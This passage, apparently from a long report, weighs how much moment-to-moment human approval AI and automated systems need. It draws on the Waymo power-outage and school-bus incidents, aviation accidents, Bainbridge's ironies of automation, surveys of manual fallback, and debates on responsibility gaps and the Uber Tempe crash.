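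Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing with the state's utilities commission. Lights began to fail at noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

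Such a queue can build up suddenly. Suppose 40 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 80 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes two and a half minutes to reach the front. The queue can't grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

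Every car relied on the same assistants as a safeguard. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests for help are more or less independent, and a few dozen people can answer them all. The power cut made hundreds of cars request help at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile networks failed too, which could have cut cars off from their assistants. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so the order in which staff released them mattered. Answering each car separately doesn't account for that order.

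The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, and an alert warns them when the cars' questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes the company's Chinmay Jain as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at such lights. This is a small example of the proposal, since a person makes one strategic decision, that the area has no power, instead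 of answering hundreds of tactical questions from the cars.

But Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". More staff, or a decision to suspend the service at noon, would also have prevented most of the trouble. The power cut is therefore strong evidence against making hundreds of machines depend on a small group of people. It is weaker evidence that the machines need no one, since people had to retrieve the last 63 cars.

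Three weeks later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car had been right to stop, and the assistant's answer led it to do something dangerous, so this case counts against approvals, as the power cut does. But waiting was the safe choice in Austin, whereas in San Francisco it blocked an ambulance. A rule about when to wait has to distinguish the two situations, and the car in Austin had asked for help because it couldn't make that distinction itself.

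Waymo's remote staff get fewer questions from its cars, but the company still has other problems. More than 30 of its cars got stuck at the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026 and blocked a car park for hours, according to KQED, a local broadcaster. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that in November the state called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways. The state did so because of incidents in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban is itself a strategic decision, made by officials who don't approve single manoeuvres but can restrict the conditions under which the cars operate.

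### Where automatic protection has done better

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with the other aircraft and advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The sequence below follows the German investigators' 2004 report.

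| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems warn their crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The systems advise the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 8 | The system advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system was advising a climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their system advised. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. The controller was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled the telephone lines and part of his warning equipment. He did not know what the systems were advising. The investigators found that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the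 systems' advice.

The rules at the time were ambiguous about which instruction had priority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the system's advice even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Controllers must not interfere while an aircraft is responding to that advice.

The Überlingen collision is a good argument for deciding in advance who has priority, but less obviously one for removing people, because pilots still carry out the advice themselves. The Boeing's crew followed their system's advice and still died, because the system can only work if the other aircraft cooperates. The system also didn't reverse its advice when one aircraft moved the wrong way, and engineers improved this logic in a later version. The new priority rule helped mainly by making the pilots predictable to each other's systems.

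The F-16's ground-collision system is a clearer example because it flies the aircraft itself. Earlier systems only warned the pilot to pull up, which doesn't help a pilot who is unconscious or doesn't believe the instruments. The US Air Force credits the automatic version with saving at least ten pilots since 2014. These rescues are strong evidence for this kind of protection because in several of them the pilot couldn't have acted.

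Lists of successes like this one leave out the failures. MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted without pilot approval, and one crew, flying from Denpasar, survived by switching it off.

### From automatic guards to autonomous AI

Most of these precedents have something in common that weakens the case for autonomous AI.

| Precedent | Logic | What it decides | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Fixed | When to open a breaker | Choose its settings, restore the line |
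| Reactor protection | Fixed | When to shut down and start cooling | Start protection early if needed, take over later |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fixed | Whether to climb or descend | Fly the manoeuvre and the rest of the flight |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Fixed | When to roll level and pull up | Fly before and after the recovery |
| Waymo's cars | Largely learned | Every manoeuvre | Answer questions, choose where and when the cars operate |

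The first four are guards or similar systems. Each chooses among a handful of actions based on a few measurements, and engineers can specify the correct choice in advance. Their record supports giving fixed logic the final decision in an emergency, but it provides very little evidence for or against the other half of the proposal, which is to let a learned component choose all the ordinary actions between emergencies.

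Supporters of taking people out of moment-to-moment decisions also need to show that an AI component with a guard is at least as safe as the conventional controller or person it replaces would be with the same guard. At ENEOS the AI saved steam while operators remained on the loop, so its record mostly concerns efficiency. The guard also works with people still approving decisions. A high-level switch closes the valve just as quickly whether or not a person approved the last pump speed. A plant can therefore install the guard, keep human approval for slow decisions that are hard to undo, and drop the approval requirement for the rest.

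The robotaxis are the best evidence for the missing premise, because the AI makes every moment-to-moment decision and people can't intervene in time to prevent most crashes. At the March hearing, Waymo said that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. The difference is large, and these crashes happen often enough to count, but the company made the comparison itself. Deaths are harder to assess. In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles. By the 3/n rule, even with no deaths over that distance, the data would only show a rate below three per 100 million miles, and the average on American roads is about 1.3.

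AI driving is also easier to compare with human performance than AI plant control is, because millions of people drive and their record provides a baseline. Nobody has such a record for a refinery tower that a single AI component controls, and in most plants the alternative to the AI is a conventional controller that seldom fails.

### Watching for systemic failure

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Santoro (2026) proposes that people monitor the system as a whole instead of making individual decisions. In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or drones see a white van. Attacking it risks killing civilians, and leaving it alone risks missing a bomb. No system can eliminate both errors, so someone has to decide how much of each is acceptable. Santoro wants commanders and designers to decide this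 beforehand instead of leaving it to whoever is under fire. Operators would then watch for drift or strange outputs and step in if the system breaks down, but they would not second-guess individual calls. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro makes a similar argument for police dispatch and emergency response.

One objection to removing people is that the next situation may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Santoro replies that a hurried person may do no better than a model in a new situation, and that clear rules matter most when intuition is least reliable. That is a fair point, but if neither the person nor the model can be trusted, it doesn't favour the model. A plant often has a third option, which is to stop and put the equipment into its safe state.

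The argument also assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. This may be true of a soldier watching the same video feed, but it is often false in a plant, where an operator can smell petrol, phone a colleague or check the tank with a dipstick. Santoro also suggests that any cue systematic enough to guide a person could be added to the model, which may be possible, but someone would have to think of the cue first.

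Monitoring a system for rare breakdowns is the kind of task Mackworth's volunteers did badly, but software can do much of it by counting. Suppose a tank's guard normally intervenes twice a month and then intervenes eight times in one month. If the interventions are independent, chance alone would produce eight or more in a month about once in 900 months, so the plant has good reason to take the AI component out of service and look for a cause. This check doesn't require anyone to watch a screen or decide whether any one of the eight commands was reasonable.

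Such counts reveal a problem only after several errors, so they can't catch a first error that gets past the guard. Waymo's new alert for a surge of questions would probably have shortened the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension of service in San Francisco. It would not have helped with the school bus in Austin, where the failure was a single wrong answer to a single question from one car.

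## The case for keeping people in moment-to-moment decisions

A person at the controls can sometimes catch an error that gets past the guard. Supporters of keeping people in moment-to-moment decisions argue that people handle events no designer foresaw and correct many failures that never reach the accident statistics. They also warn that people who stop running a system lose the ability to take it over, and that setting limits in advance gives less control than it seems to. Each argument has some good evidence, but little of it comes from AI-controlled plants.

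### Events that nobody foresaw

Sharma and Pursiainen start from the premise that some infrastructure failures spread from one network to another in ways nobody modelled, and that people may understand a crisis only afterwards, if at all. They don't expect better technology to remove such surprises, and want to vary the human role by task instead.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Suitable tasks |
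|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Take no part in single actions | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of electrical failures |
| On the loop | Watch, interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady running |
| In the loop | Approve each action | Restoring service after an outage, reconfiguring a network |
| In command | Set goals, limits and the points at which the AI must refer a decision to people | Large-scale failures, cyberwarfare, disaster recovery |

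An operator may use several modes at once or switch between them. For example, an energy company's staff might supervise inspection drones on an ordinary day and take command during a large outage.

The paper tests none of this, and its last row fits awkwardly with its argument. If an AI component behaves unpredictably in new conditions, a crisis is a poor time to let it act freely within limits. That arrangement makes sense only if people keep revising the limits during the crisis or switch the AI off. The argument from surprise also matters less where equipment has a safe state. A switch that closes the tank's inlet valve works even if nobody foresaw what made the level rise. Surprises are harder to deal with in an aircraft because it has to keep flying.

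On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut wiring and damaged the hydraulic and fuel systems. The aircraft's computers displayed dozens of fault messages, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. The Australian investigators' 2013 report describes how the pilots also used their own judgement. They decided not to move fuel between tanks because they weren't sure the damaged fuel system was intact. When the program for calculating landing distance found no solution, they removed entries that mattered only on a wet runway, since the runway was dry. The program then showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed, and nobody on board was hurt.

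Nobody had written a procedure for that combination of damage, so this is good evidence that people can cope with situations the rules don't cover. But the crew had more than an hour and a half, and there were five pilots in the cockpit. Flight-control computers with fixed logic also helped keep the aircraft controllable.

The pilots of British Midland Flight 92 had less time and relied on a mistaken assumption about their aircraft. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of their Boeing 737 on the way from London to Belfast, causing heavy vibration and smoke. According to the British investigators' 1990 report, the captain thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and inferred from the layout of the air conditioning that the right engine had failed. That reasoning was right for other aircraft he had flown, but not for this one. The crew throttled back the healthy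 right engine within about 20 seconds. The vibration happened to ease, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis, so they shut the engine down. The left engine failed on the approach, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress narrows people's attention and makes them less able to handle complexity. Two accidents can't show how often improvisation succeeds, but the difference between them suggests that people help most when they have time to check their ideas. This favours keeping them in slow decisions more than in fast ones. A guard could check people's commands as well as an AI component's. At Kegworth, a simple rule could have prompted a second look before anyone shut down the engine with the lower vibration reading.

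### The failures people quietly correct

Analysts find human error in up to 80% of aircraft accidents, and some planners have used that figure to argue for aircraft with fewer pilots or none. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object in the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that the figure comes from a small and unrepresentative sample. The industry collects a lot of data on failures but lacks data on what people do to make ordinary flights succeed.

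The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, tried to estimate the missing number. ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024) takes one figure from safety audits, which indicate that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Between 2007 and 2016, there were also about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, the calculation is

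629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

Pilots therefore step in about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes.

ALPA calls this a thought exercise. It doesn't show that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause, because many malfunctions are minor and would not have ended in a crash even if the pilots had done nothing. The union also has an interest in keeping pilots in the cockpit.

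The calculation is more useful for working out how good a replacement for pilots would have to be. Suppose an automatic system prevented all accidents involving human error and correctly handled 99.99% of the malfunctions that pilots now manage. It would mishandle about 16 malfunctions for each accident it prevented. If more than one of those 16 led to a crash, flying would become more dangerous. Nobody can say whether that would happen without knowing how serious the malfunctions are.

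A plant can collect some of this information before it removes anyone from moment-to-moment decisions. During a trial period like the one at ENEOS, it can log every recommendation its operators reject and simulate what would have happened if they had accepted it. The results would show how many dangerous errors the operators catch and how often they reject good advice.

### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

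People who are good at handling surprises may not stay good at it once a machine does the ordinary work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in a 1983 article, "Ironies of automation". She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

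The vigilance experiments show why watching is hard. Bainbridge gave several reasons why taking over is hard too:

- Manual skills fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for years may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth.
- Operators need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to respond suddenly to an alarm doesn't have that time.
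- A takeover usually happens when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned the manual skills.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. The FAA's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a review of cockpit automation, had already raised concerns about pilots losing knowledge and skills.

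There is some evidence that AI has a similar effect. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

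Lost skill matters only if someone may need it, which is why few people worry that office workers can't operate a lift by hand. If a plant's fallback controller is a conventional program that can run the process indefinitely, its operators need less manual skill than if they had to take over themselves. They still have to understand the process well enough to restart it after finding the fault.

### How many plants could run by hand

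The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, asked 696 people in industrial security whether their critical processes could keep running safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Fifteen percent said their sites were fully capable of it, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know, according to Zorz's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). The OT Cyber Coalition cites the 15% figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report urging the US government to make infrastructure more resilient, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

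The survey covered the loss of a plant's whole central control system, not dependence on AI. A plant that switches off an AI component can often return to its conventional controllers, which is much easier than operating without the central system. The answers are also self-assessments, and Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven technology vendors sponsored the survey.

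Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but that may overstate their involvement. The most common roles in the previous year's survey were security analysts, managers and architects (Christopher, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, 2025). Some of the 40% may not have known the answer because running the plant isn't their job.

Still, the survey gives good reason to doubt that plants have tested their last fallback, manual control. SANS separately asked security executives what would happen if attackers took over their business network. All who answered expected production to continue, 62% of them by switching temporarily to manual controls. Yet only 58% of their exercise programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend, compared with 83% for business IT security staff. In the main survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees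 would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Those veterans may be the experienced manual operators Bainbridge described.

### Proving a fallback by exercise

One proposal is to make plants demonstrate their fallback regularly, for example by running for 72 hours without AI. At the petrol tank, such an exercise could go like this:

1. Managers decide in advance which signs will take the AI component out of service, such as two gauges that disagree or a pump speed that keeps swinging.
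2. An instructor simulates one of these signs. The operator on duty switches the AI off without having to ask anyone.
3. Staff time how long the operator takes to bring the level under steady control, and compare the result with a target, such as 30 minutes.
4. Crews run the tank for the rest of the 72 hours with the conventional controller, and by hand for part of each shift.
5. The AI returns as an adviser first. It gets control back once operators have compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

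An annual 72-hour exercise takes up 0.8% of the year, so it gives up less than 1% of what the AI saves. But it also provides little practice. Seventy-two hours is nine eight-hour shifts, so at a plant with five crews, each crew would get one or two shifts a year. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, alternatively, practice on a simulator.

Exercises seem to make people more confident, but the surveys don't measure how much better they perform. SecurityWeek reports that in the 2024 SANS survey, organisations that tested more often were more confident that they could operate manually. In 2026, 27% of all respondents expected to restore their most important site within a day. The figure was 46% among those that tested at least annually and had fully included control systems in their recovery planning. Hinton notes that these are estimates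 and cites another company's finding that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Only 29% of organisations test every year, and 16% have never formally tested.

An exercise can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. John Strand, a security company owner quoted by The IT Nerd, says that operators can't isolate some old equipment from the network without serious problems. A plant can practise the riskiest steps on a simulator, but Bainbridge noted that a simulator can't cover faults nobody has thought of.

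### Whether setting limits is enough

Supporters of the proposal can reply that people control the tank if they get the results they want, even if they don't run the pump. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control exists at several levels, and someone who loses it at a lower level can still have it at a higher one. A depot manager who never chooses a pump speed may therefore be fully in control of the petrol supply.

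But a fixed limit on the level doesn't provide everything that Chin and colleagues say control requires. The manager must be able to change the goals when circumstances change. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs the process. The AI component's goals must fit the manager's.

Suppose the guard at the tank only prevents overfilling. The AI component could let the tank run almost empty before a holiday weekend, or start and stop the pump until the motor burned out, and the guard would stop neither. A manager who gets a monthly report and can change only the maximum level has very little control over what happens below it. With a daily report, a low-level alarm and the authority to switch the AI off, the same manager could prevent the shortage.

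In *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military AI, Annett and Giordano (2026) make a stronger objection. They argue that when a system acts within limits that people set beforehand, people have less influence at the moment it matters most. They would adjust the AI's autonomy to the mission and its risk, and require human approval when an operation reaches defined thresholds. The essay offers no measurements, but it identifies a real weakness in limits that nobody can revise during an operation. Annett and Giordano also count authority over a system's design as human involvement, so they don't insist that a person approve every action.

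Strategic control is enough when people can learn of a bad result and change the limits before the damage becomes permanent. They have hours to do so when a petrol level is falling. But if an agent deletes the only backups of a database, changing the agent's permissions afterwards will not restore them.

### What practitioners say

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields including defence, energy, car-making and banking in March and April 2026. Nearly all agreed that having a person approve the AI's work is the current default, and many expected to move towards supervision. None described an organisation where people only set goals and limits and the AI works with little supervision.

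A consultant on underwater robots for energy companies said, "For the energy industry, I wholeheartedly support human in the loop." But he meant this mainly as a starting point, and expected companies to "incrementally release the human" as they gained confidence. In one case he described, engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating their controlled tests. It went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its fail-safe. The incident supports gradual release, and is also a minor example of a guard working.

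A practitioner in defence surveillance said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, but he expected the law to change quickly in a war. Others worried about skills. A banker said that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its answers, and a practitioner in financial analytics feared that junior engineers would never gain the understanding they need to check AI-generated work.

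These interviews are weak evidence about control rooms because they mostly concern generative AI in software engineering and the researchers didn't choose a representative sample. Bosch and colleagues propose that an organisation runs into trouble when it gives AI more authority than its testing, data, containment and human oversight can support. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

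### Matching the human role to the task

The arguments on both sides support an intermediate position, in which the human role depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and how unfamiliar the situation is. Three tasks illustrate this.

| Task | Time available | Can people undo a mistake? | How familiar is it? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit on a power line | Milliseconds | Usually, by reconnecting the line | Very | Out of the loop, with a fixed-logic relay deciding |
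| Adjusting the valves on the ENEOS tower | About 15 minutes | Usually, at the next adjustment | Usually very | On the loop, with the AI component acting inside a guard |
| Reconnecting a power line after a storm | Minutes to hours | No, if a repair crew is touching the line | Storm damage differs each time | In the loop, with a person approving each step |

The last row is consistent with Sharma and Pursiainen, who assign service restoration to people in the loop. Approval protects the repair crew only if the approver has information the AI lacks, such as a call from the crew confirming that everyone is clear.

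A task can also move from one row to another. If the tower receives an unusual feedstock, the AI component may be operating outside its training data, and its operators should go back to approving its actions. Such changes are hard to notice, but fixed checks can help by returning decisions to people when gauges disagree, when an input falls outside the range of the training data or when maintenance is under way. These checks will miss a new situation in which every sensor reading is normal, so operators also need the authority to take control when something seems wrong, without having to prove it first.

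Some decisions are urgent, irreversible and unfamiliar all at once, and neither a person nor an AI component is likely to make them well. Engineers can sometimes change the task by slowing the process, adding a safe state or keeping a larger margin. Otherwise, the operator has to decide beforehand whether to run the process in those conditions, for example, whether to keep a power line heavily loaded when a storm is coming.

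## Who is accountable when no person made the decision

Suppose the petrol tank overflows while an AI component runs the pump within limits that people set months earlier. Nobody chose the pump speed, so it may be unclear who is accountable. Accountability involves three separate questions: who can explain what happened, who is to blame, and who has to pay for the harm.

A company can accept liability for an automated system's failure without any individual being convicted, as happened after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Investigators could explain the crashes in detail, partly because people had written the rules that MCAS, the flight-control software, followed. Boeing paid, and in 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight. But prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA about the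 software, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Accountability can also prevent harm. DeBardeleben points out that human operators know a bad decision could damage their careers, which may influence them before they act. An AI component has no career, and the threat of a lawsuit affects it only through the company that deploys it. The company therefore has to respond to that threat by putting limits and checks on the component before anything goes wrong.

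### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the instructions settle who had control. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.
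3. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its training and surroundings. Its makers can't read its rules or predict everything it will do.
4. Its operators often can't supervise it either, because it has more information than they do or works too fast.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions, and blaming anyone for them would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he wants law and morality to deal with the gap in responsibility.

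The third step is most convincing for machines that keep learning in service, like the lift. Safety engineers can avoid much of this problem by freezing the AI component before installation, as the draft aviation standard requires. A frozen component can still surprise its developers, but they can test the version that people will use. A guard weakens the fourth step, because nobody has to follow every pump speed to prevent an overfill.

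The argument also requires more foresight than is usually needed for blame. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, since knowing that 97% of lifts perform well doesn't rule out an error by one of them. But a manager who knows that an AI component makes about one dangerous error a year knows enough to decide whether to accept that risk. A manager who accepts it without a working guard can fairly be blamed for that decision, even though nobody could have predicted the particular error.

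Some accidents may still be nobody's fault. Matthias accepts this for ordinary machines too. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Taxes and insurance can spread such losses, so victims can still be compensated.

### Tracking and tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame for drinking before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend this reasoning to machines. The people who designed a machine, set its limits or approved its use can be responsible for what it does. They don't think a person has to approve each action, but they set two conditions for meaningful human control.

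The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Good results so far are not enough, because the system must also respond correctly if the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

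The tank's guard tracks one reason well, the need to prevent an overfill. The AI component may track it less well. If every delivery in its records ended at dawn, it may have learned to slow the pump at dawn instead of when the tank is nearly full. The fault would not show until someone scheduled a daytime delivery. The guard would then prevent an overfill, but neither the guard nor the AI component would respond if a fitter were working on the pump.

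Engineers can sometimes meet the tracking condition by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Locking off the pump's power during maintenance works the same way.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

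A depot could easily fail this test. The AI supplier may know that the training data included no delivery at twice the usual rate, but assume the depot manager will handle such deliveries. The manager may accept responsibility for the depot, but believe the component can handle any delivery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and military commanders and conclude it leaves a responsibility gap.

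The reply to Matthias therefore depends on what the company does before deployment. It can close this gap by giving the manager a list of situations in which the system hasn't been tested and the authority to refuse the system. But meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also don't specify how reliably a system must track the relevant reasons, so a regulator would have to add a threshold for each use before applying their conditions as a pass-or-fail test.

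### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Managers at Three Mile Island had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage in its pipes. During the accident, a relief valve jammed open, and the control room didn't display the water level that operators needed to know. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. Newspapers, relying on statements from the plant's managers and officials, mainly attributed the accident to human error.

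Certification can push blame towards operators too. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced up over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. By that standard, the autopilot had worked correctly and only the pilots could have failed. The certificate didn't cover how well the pilots and autopilot worked together.

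Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the machine. Elish says this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction and because investigators had already spent months on the case before the public heard about it. Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are.

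If a plant's operators no longer have to approve forty pump commands a minute, the plant has removed one moral crumple zone, a role in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The plant may create another if a junior engineer has to sign off the guard's limits without the time to study them or the authority to change them.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

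| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software finds that steering will no longer work, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The car starts to slow down and sounds its first warning |
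| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. Its designers hadn't considered that people might cross outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded Herzberg's earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

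Uber had also disabled the modified Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. According to Elish, the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months earlier, and that the team running the tests had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

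The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

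Vasquez, the operator, was the only one to face criminal charges, but Uber paid the settlement to the family. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is therefore only partly correct in stating that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, since she was reportedly streaming a television show. But Uber had given one person a long monitoring task with almost nothing to do, and experiments show that people do such tasks badly. The case fits Elish's account well and gives little support to Matthias's. Investigators could identify choices by many people that contributed to Herzberg's death, but the criminal courts dealt only with Vasquez.

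### How human oversight can fail

Chiodo and colleagues classify human oversight by how much a person's answers can change the outcome. They borrow the idea of an oracle from the theory of computation, where it means an outside source that a program can pause to query. In their version, the oracle is a person.

| Arrangement | At the tank | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring: the person can only let the machine continue or stop it | An operator watches the filling and has a stop button | Inattention, too little time, reluctance to stop the machine |
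| Endpoint action: the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result | The AI offers three filling schedules and an operator picks one | A misleading display, or one biased judgement that nobody checks |
| Involved interaction: the person answers several questions that can each change the result | An operator and the AI plan the week's deliveries together | Fatigue, unclear roles, many exchanges that change very little |

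One analysis groups the causes of failure into five categories (the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures) and finds all five in the Tempe collision. The software misclassified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, the warning came too late, the set-up allowed the driver to watch a video, and the driver wasn't paying attention. The analysis counts the law's failure to hold Uber accountable as the outside failure.

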